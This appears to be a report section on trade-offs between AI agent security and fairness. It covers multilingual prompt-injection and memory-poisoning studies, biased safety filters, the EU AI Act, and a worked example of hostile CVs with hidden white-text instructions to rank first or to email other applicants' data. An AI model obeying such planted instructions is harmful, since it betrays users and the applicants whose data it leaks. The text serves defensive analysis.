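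*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) introduced two more methods. The influence attack uses gradients and lets the attacker choose how much to damage accuracy and fairness, but it can be slow. The anchoring attack places poisoned examples close to chosen members of a group, which shifts the model's decisions about similar people. It is subtler but gives the attacker less control over accuracy. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) combined attacks on accuracy and attacks on fairness in a single framework.

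A developer who checks only average accuracy could easily miss this kind of poisoning. Suppose 2% of the email assistant's harmless mail is in Hindi, and poisoning raises its filter's false positive rate on Hindi from 1% to 20%. The overall false positive rate rises only from 1% to about 1.4%.

*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* leaves open whether existing defences against poisoning would stop its attacks. All three papers attack conventional classifiers, so they don't estimate how much poisoned text would make an agent protect one group less than another.

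### Attacks on agents in different languages

*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement for agents. It translated four agent benchmarks into 11 languages, and native speakers checked about a quarter of the translations. The security part consists of 400 tasks from ASB, with fixed attacks that include prompt injection and memory poisoning. The tests ran three times in each language, with the same agent, tools and settings. The table gives attack success rates for selected languages.

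| Language | GPT-5 mini | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 32.7% | 48.2% |
| Spanish | 39.2% | 57.6% |
| German | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 51.6% |
| Hindi | 55.0% | 63.3% |
| Portuguese | 57.0% | 63.8% |
| Chinese | 58.7% | 44.7% |
| Average of all 11 languages other than English | 47.3% | 57.2% |

GPT-5 mini did worse in every other language than in English. Its scores in the 11 translated languages also differed by up to 19.5 points, while chance alone would produce a gap of about 8 points with this many tasks. The ranking of languages depends on the model, since Chinese was the least safe language with GPT-5 mini and the safest with Qwen2, a Chinese model. A shortage of training text can't fully explain these differences, because GPT-5 mini resisted attacks better in Hebrew than in Portuguese.

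The same users may also get less useful work from an agent. On a benchmark of general assistant tasks, an agent using OpenAI's o1 answered 47.4% of questions correctly in English and 35.8% on average in the other languages. Translating everything into English first raised the share of correct answers to 42% and lowered GPT-5 mini's average attack success rate from 47.3% to 40.4%, still well above the English rate.

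Hofman and colleagues contradict themselves about whether they translated the attack prompts. They write in one place that they left the prompts unchanged, and in another that direct translations of English jailbreaks got past the agent. If the prompts stayed in English, the results would mean that agents are worse at spotting an English attack during a Chinese task; if they were translated, the results would mean that agents are worse at resisting attacks in Chinese. A developer would need to know which is true before deciding what to train on.

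Other tests of agents found smaller or less consistent differences between languages. *NameTrap* (2026) used misleading variable names to try to make coding agents write insecure code, and compared English with Traditional Chinese requests on six agents built on the same Qwen model. With Chinese requests, the attack success rate fell from 56% to 37% for Aider but barely changed for OpenAI's Codex. Whether Chinese made an agent safer or less safe depended on the software around the model. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested whether users could get agents to help with illegal tasks in seven languages. Language had little effect, and GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. Because this test measured misuse by the agent's own user, an agent could do equally well in every language and still be easier to hijack in some of them.

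*Hidden in Memory* (2026) planted false memories using English attack text placed in documents written in 20 other languages. Its strongest attack stored the false memory 99.5% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 66% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. An optimised defensive prompt reduced both rates to zero, but an attack adapted to it still succeeded 4.5% of the time on GPT-5.5. The test used ten documents per language, which is too few to show which languages are at greater risk.

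Almost nobody has tested injections in mixed-language text. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (Madhusudhanan, 2026) tested them on an Indian model, Sarvam-105B. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 16 attempts in English, 1 of 16 in Tamil and 5 of 15 in Tanglish, a mix of Tamil and English. Madhusudhanan warns against ranking the languages on so few attempts. Similarly small samples gave inconsistent results when the study tested the model's reasoning mode. Turning it on seemed to reduce successful attacks from 5 of 12 to 1 of 11 in a pilot, but they went from 2 of 12 to 3 of 12 in a second round.

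A low attack success rate can also mean that a model isn't very competent in a language. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested jailbreaks of two small chat models in Indian languages. Attacks that asked in Punjabi for help with illegal activities worked 69% of the time, and 82% when the model had to answer in English. Tests of agents should therefore also report utility in each language.

### Filters in different languages

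Most evidence on filters concerns hate speech or jailbreaks. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested five open systems in 11 languages on sentences that native speakers had written or checked. The harmless sentences deliberately resembled hate speech, for instance by quoting it to condemn it, so the false positive rates are far higher than they would be for ordinary mail. The hateful sentences contained no slurs or swearing. These are the results for two of the larger systems, Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) and PolyGuard (7 billion).

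| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless text flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless text flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both systems flagged less harmless text in Hindi than in other languages because they flagged less Hindi of any kind, including hate speech. Comparing only false positives would therefore make it seem that the systems treat Hindi speakers best. One group can also face high rates of both errors. PolyGuard flagged more harmless text in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate speech in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

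A larger model can widen the gap between languages. The paper measured how often each system scores a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. Going from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version raised the average score from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and Hindi stayed at 0.54. These systems were built to judge requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, so the test may understate what they can do. Two of the paper's three authors work for a company that sells safety software.

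A detector can also perform similarly across languages while missing most attacks in all of them. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) tested a detector that compares prompts with known jailbreaks. With the false positive rate held to about 1%, it caught 5.1% of attacks in English and between 5.4% and 8.6% in machine-translated Russian, Chinese and Arabic. With a looser setting, it caught half of the English attacks but flagged 29% of harmless English prompts.

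There seem to be no published false positive rates for injection detectors on mixed-language text or on text by people writing in a second language. Detectors of AI-written text, which perform a different task, have shown large gaps in these rates. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that one such detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports that a commercial detector flagged about 23% of English essays by non-native writers, compared with an average of 61% for the detectors in a 2023 study. It also found no significant gap between native and non-native writers of Czech. These results are a good reason to test injection detectors on such text, but they don't show how often injection detectors would wrongly flag it.

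### Dialects

Filters may misjudge people who write in a dialect even in English, the language most filters handle best. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The training labels were part of the problem, since people called fewer of these tweets offensive when they knew the writer's likely dialect.

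Language models that act as judges have a similar bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models rate texts in African American and in standard English. All but one rated the African American English texts as more toxic on average. The difference in toxicity was small (0.09 on the paper's scale), but the difference in how professional the texts sounded was much larger (0.77). The bias may also enter through training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding that reward models, which score answers during training, are about 4% less accurate on texts in African American English.

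Different filters can fail the same dialect speakers in opposite ways. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested image generators with prompts in five English dialects, including Indian and Jamaican English. One text filter blocked too many harmless prompts, while OpenAI's moderation service missed too many harmful ones. The image generator handled the dialects similarly, so the disparity came from the safety filters around it. Agents often have similar filters, but none of these studies measured whether an agent refuses legitimate requests more often for some users than others.

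### Injections in job applications

When an agent ranks people, an injection by one person can harm the others. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding subtle self-promotion, but no qualifications, to résumés. This reliably improved an applicant's rank when the candidates were similar and few of them did it. When the candidates differed more in quality, the injection helped less on average, but sometimes put a weaker candidate above a stronger one. Honest applicants therefore lose most when injection is rare, which is also when employers have the least reason to look for it.

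*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found manipulated résumés in two collections from working hiring systems. Some contained hidden instructions to the model, and others contained hidden skills or invented experience. The rate of manipulation varied with applicants' demographics, industry and type of job. A vulnerable screening system will favour groups that use injections more, while a strict detector may reject more of their applications, including harmless résumés with unusual formatting. Neither study measured how injections or detectors change the share of each group that gets hired, and neither covers lending.

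Screening can be biased without any attack, and removing every injection would not remove that bias. In the study of 19 models, all of them rated writers of African American English as less employable, and the gap was statistically significant for 14.

### What data filters remove

Developers filter training data to remove toxic and poisoned text, but these filters can also remove harmless text by or about particular groups. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters those reports described. The filters reduced harmful content but left vulnerable groups more under-represented.

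*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four such filters and three guard models on English sentences from Common Crawl. One of the filters is a list of sexual words that developers used to clean C4, a well-known training set. The table shows the share of sentences flagged, grouped by whom they mention.

| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
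|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The rates are this high because the comparison includes only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The choice of filters therefore affects the size of the gaps, and the table doesn't show how much ordinary text about each group a developer would lose by using the filters. The most extreme result may reflect the subject of the pages more than the group. Llama Guard flagged 96% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26% for other regions, but 99% of those sentences also contained a word from the sexual list. Many of them may have come from pornographic sites.

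Two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers had chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5% isn't the filters' usual false positive rate. The students sometimes disagreed with each other. They wanted to remove some advertisements for sex work as degrading and to keep others because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

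Text that mentions a group is different from text written by its members. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 filters on texts in African American English, partly because C4's word list was known to remove a disproportionate share of such texts. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes the same pattern for training-data filters more generally. Boisvert and colleagues tested guard models on poisoned traces but didn't compare false positives between groups, so it is unknown whether filtering for poison has a similar effect. None of these studies trained an agent on the filtered data to see whether the groups whose writing was removed ended up less well protected.

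## Laws, standards and ethical duties alongside security

Most developers are free to ignore whether their defences protect some groups less than others. The European Union's 2024 AI Act, which lawmakers amended in July 2026, will change that for some developers by requiring the same systems to be both secure and fair.

### Which agents the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products, because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

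Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could weaken security. Agent developers often replace the underlying model, and the new one may resist injection better. If the replacement counts as a significant change, developers could have a reason to keep the weaker model to avoid the new duties.

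The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, who sells a system under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, shows that people who use AI privately have no duties as deployers. The email assistant is probably not subject to the high-risk rules, because Annex III doesn't list reading someone's mail or paying their bills.

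### Security under Article 15

The wording on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a high-risk system's life. Robustness here means coping with errors and faults, including those that arise when the system deals with people or other systems. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what the system does. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against:

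- data poisoning, which the Act defines as manipulating the training data set
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model

Prompt injection isn't on the list, but a CV with a hidden instruction still falls under the general duty to resist outsiders, and it probably counts as an input designed to make the model err. Memory poisoning fits the list less well, since it changes neither the training data nor the model, but the general duty should cover it too.

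Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article doesn't require them to publish how often attacks succeed. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. The choice of benchmark will matter because some of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke would pass under a standard that accepted static tests. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), also find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms to machine learning research before the standards are final.

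The 2026 amendments also copy into the Act a rule that a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. There is no equivalent rule for bias.

### Data quality and bias under Article 10

Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train and test high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible. Providers must record where the data came from, check it for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them.

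Some of this work also helps security. A provider who knows the origin of each dataset can remove a poisoned one more easily. But a filter that removes suspicious text can make the remaining data less representative, as the measurements of training-data filters showed. The article also appears to cover security components. If a high-risk agent includes a trained injection detector, the detector's training data is part of what the provider used to develop the system. A detector trained almost entirely on English would then be hard to justify in a product for applicants who write in several languages.

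Most companies that build agents don't train the underlying model, so they can't examine its training data. The amended Article 25 requires them to agree in writing with their suppliers on the information, technical access and help they need to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open.

Articles 10 and 15 apply together, and neither takes priority. Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to a rule for conflicts. It requires providers to consider how measures for different requirements interact and to find an appropriate balance. A provider couldn't excuse a discriminatory filter by pointing to its low attack success rate, but the Act doesn't specify how much protection to give up to narrow the gap between groups.

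### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To find out whether a filter blocks one ethnic group more than another, a developer may need to know people's ethnicity. EU data protection law normally restricts the use of such data, along with data on health or political opinions. The new Article 4a allows it for detecting and correcting bias if the developer meets all of these conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
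2. Technical limits on reuse and up-to-date security measures, including pseudonymisation, protect the data.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
4. No other party receives or accesses the data.
5. The developer deletes the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The developer's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

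The permission used to cover only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other systems and models, though it does not require these added groups to look for bias. The National Law Review reports that Europe's data protection authorities had asked for such uses to remain strictly necessary and narrowly defined. The final text includes the words "strictly necessary".

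These conditions protect people, since a thief could use a stolen list of applicants by ethnicity to harm them. But they fit poorly with how developers test security. Outside testers hired to attack the system can't use the sensitive data, because other parties may not access it. Developers also need to repeat their tests after every update, but must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Synthetic test sets avoid both problems. They may be enough for comparisons between languages or dialects, and if they are, the first condition prohibits using the sensitive data.

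### Providers of the largest models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that could cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model poses such a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The rules have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendments didn't postpone them.

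activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the duties. Providers must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that testing should take place before the first release in particular, by the provider's own staff or outsiders, and that the model needs adequate cybersecurity whether the provider sells it alone or inside a product.

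The adversarial testing required by Article 55 only has to look for systemic risks. One hijacked inbox wouldn't count, but a weakness that let the same email hijack millions of assistants might. Article 55 has no equivalent of Article 10's requirement for representative data. Discrimination matters under these rules only if it is serious and widespread enough to be a systemic risk, so a provider could satisfy Article 55 without comparing attack success rates between languages.

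### Guidance without legal force

NIST's documents deal with the conflict most directly. Its 2025 taxonomy of attacks warns that making a system more robust against attack may make it less accurate and less fair, as Xu and colleagues found with images. It says most organisations will have to accept trade-offs and set priorities according to the system and its use. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists the qualities of trustworthy AI, including security, privacy, and fairness with harmful bias managed. It notes that measurements can reveal a trade-off but can't settle it, and leaves that decision to organisations, asking them to make it openly and give their reasons.

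American standards for agents are at an earlier stage. NIST asked the public for comments on the security of AI agents, and Anthropic was among those that replied, in March 2026. The request contains no instructions for developers on security or on conflicts between security and fairness.

David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises designers to limit the damage from prompt injection, because it may never be fully mitigated. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The post doesn't discuss fairness. OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The list includes hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges and poisoned memory, but none of its ten entries concerns discrimination. It is useful for checking a system against attacks, but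 a developer could work through all of it without noticing that a filter blocks one group's mail.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks organisations to limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and help users take responsibility. It lists biased or unfair actions as risks alongside unauthorised actions and data breaches, but doesn't rank them.

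The Frontier Model Forum's brief of June 2026 discusses how security trades off against usability, user friction and privacy, but not fairness. It tells deployers to weigh restrictions on an agent against its usefulness. For example, it suggests granting permissions for a single task and revoking them afterwards, but acknowledges that this interferes with recurring jobs such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. A developer who read only this brief might reasonably accept a rule that slightly inconveniences the average user without checking whether it shuts a few users out completely.

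### Publishing attack methods

Milanov and Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, demonstrated an attack on agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI. When a user asks the agent to check someone else's code for security problems, text planted in that code makes the agent run the attacker's commands on the user's machine. The agents' safeguards didn't stop the attack. Milanov and Khlaaf argue that developers can't fix the flaw in the model itself, and advise against using agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure.

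If the flaw cannot be repaired, secrecy would only keep buyers from learning about the risk, while attackers could still find the method on their own. Publication also lets other researchers check a vendor's claims. Without public attack methods, nobody could have shown how weak the 12 defences were in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

The attack on Cline, which came soon after Khan published his findings, is the best evidence that publishing an attack can be dangerous. Security researchers usually reduce this danger by telling the vendor privately, then publishing after a repair or a deadline. Lisichkin did this with Google, which removed the vulnerable workflows before his article appeared. But a general injection template has no single vendor to notify, and one that beats the strongest model will often work on others. Researchers can still warn the main developers, then publish the mechanism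 and success rates while withholding the exact text. Defenders would lose little, because they need to understand the method more than they need the wording, though a skilled attacker could rebuild the text from the description.

### Logging users' data

Logs are often the only way to find out what happened. If the email assistant pays a stranger because of a note it stored weeks earlier, an investigator needs to know which email produced the note. David C recommends storing the model's full input and output, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests that agents might keep auditable records of inputs, reasons and approvals. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically.

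A full log of an email assistant's activity duplicates the inbox, including messages from friends, doctors and lawyers who never agreed to let a software company keep them. It also gives thieves another target. Osborne Clarke confirms that the AI Act doesn't override data protection law. Under that law, network security is a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as necessary. The Frontier Model Forum admits that nobody yet has a good way to monitor long, complex agent workflows without compromising privacy.

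Monitoring can also be unfair. If a filter wrongly flags one group's messages more often and staff read every flagged message, they will read a larger share of that group's harmless messages. False positives then take away people's privacy as well as their time.

A developer can reduce these problems by keeping different records for different periods. A list of tool calls, with the values used and the source of each value, is enough to trace most stolen payments, and the developer could keep it for months. The software could delete the text of the messages after a few days unless an investigation needs it. But investigators would then have less evidence of an attack discovered after several weeks, as a memory attack may well be.

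### Leaving the decision to the user

The reason to ask users to approve risky actions is that they have a right to run their own affairs. The owner of an email assistant that can make payments knows whether a new plumber is genuine, and may accept a risk that the developer would refuse. A developer who blocks payments to all new payees makes that choice for every customer.

A person's approval of an agent's action is meaningful only if they understand what could go wrong and have time to think about it. People who approve prompts out of habit do neither, and Milanov and Khlaaf discourage using even restricted agents where people work under time pressure. The Frontier Model Forum notes that users differ in skill and willingness to take risks, so a prompt that protects an engineer may not protect someone who reads the interface's language poorly. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers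 of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively and remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. This makes designers partly responsible, which seems right because they decide how many prompts there are and what they show.

Consent covers only the person who gives it. The owner of an AI assistant can accept a risk to their own money, but not to the privacy of the people who have written to them.

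### Who bears the loss

Attackers rarely pay for the harm they cause, so the loss falls on the user, the company that deployed the agent, or a developer. One argument for making developers pay is that they can improve security for all users at once, and will invest more in it if failures cost them money. Developers can also spread the cost over many customers, while a single user might lose their savings.

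Developers can answer that no known training prevents every injection, so they would be paying for crimes they couldn't have stopped. Users and deployers choose an agent's permissions, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that broader permissions increase the possible damage. Full compensation might also make users careless. The brief calls agent security a "shared responsibility" and describes what developers, deployers, tool suppliers and users can each do, but not who should compensate a victim.

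European law leaves a gap in compensation for people whose AI agents are attacked. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a copy of the Act with notes, lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches. These fines don't repay victims, and those the EU's AI Office collects go into the EU budget. The 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for purely financial loss. The owner of the email assistant would therefore have to rely on the bank or the contract to recover a stolen payment, and the developer usually writes the contract. A fairer rule would make developers pay when they omitted a cheap, well-known control, such as a check on new payees,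 and leave users responsible for controls they knowingly switched off.

### An agent that reads hostile CVs

Suppose a company uses an agent to read CVs, rank the applicants and invite the best to interviews. One applicant's CV contains an instruction, hidden in white text, to rank it first. Another's contains an instruction to email the other applicants' CVs to an outside address.

The agent is almost certainly high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists automated matching and ranking tools, citing past discrimination. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, adds that human review of the results doesn't change this by itself. A non-EU company that assesses candidates based in the EU may also have to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI*.

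If the company bought the agent as a hiring product, the seller is the provider. If the company turned a general-purpose agent into a hiring tool, it becomes the provider and takes on the duties in Articles 10 and 15. The original developer must then share documentation and known weaknesses and give access for tests. It does not have to do this if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its product, so a company should read the terms before building.

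Limiting what the model can do protects against the worst attacks. The company can have a separate model read each CV and return only fixed fields, such as qualifications and years of experience, from which ordinary software computes the ranking. The software can also send invitations from a template, so the model needs no email tool. A hostile CV then can't leak other people's data or lower their scores directly. It can still distort its own fields, and applicants can still lie about their experience, as they can on a paper CV.

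The company might add a detector for injections and reject every CV it flags, but this brings security into conflict with fairness. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants write in their second language, and 2% of each group hide an injection. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of these injections, but wrongly flags 1% of honest CVs by first-language writers and 4% of those by second-language writers.

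| | Fluent writers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Hostile CVs flagged | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Honest CVs flagged | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Honest share of flagged CVs | 35% | 69% |

In this invented example, most of the second-language writers the company rejects for cheating are honest. Loosening the detector for that group would reduce the harm, but attackers could then evade it by imitating the group's writing. Treating applicants differently by background might itself be unlawful.

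A better approach is to limit the consequences of a flag. The software can convert each CV to the text a human reader would see, which removes white text, and score what remains. A recruiter can then review the flagged CVs, instead of the software rejecting them automatically. This takes some staff time, but the agent has so little power that a missed injection does limited damage, so the company doesn't need a very strict detector.

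The company can check for gaps by comparing how often the detector flags copies of the same CV in different languages, dialects and layouts. This doesn't require knowing any real applicant's ethnicity. If such tests can't explain a gap in the actual results, Article 4a may allow the company to use sensitive data under the conditions above. The company must also keep the agent's logs for at least six months once the high-risk duties apply, and the logs will contain the applicants' personal data.

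Rejected applicants can complain to the authorities and ask for an explanation of the decision (Articles 85 and 86, according to Eduverse's notes). If invisible text in a CV template triggered the detector, telling an honest applicant would let them fix their CV. The same explanation would also help a dishonest applicant, but attackers can often learn as much by testing CVs on a copy of the product. It is harder to help an applicant who lost a place on the shortlist because someone else's CV contained an injection. The company never flagged the displaced applicant's CV, and they have no reason to suspect that another CV affected the decision.
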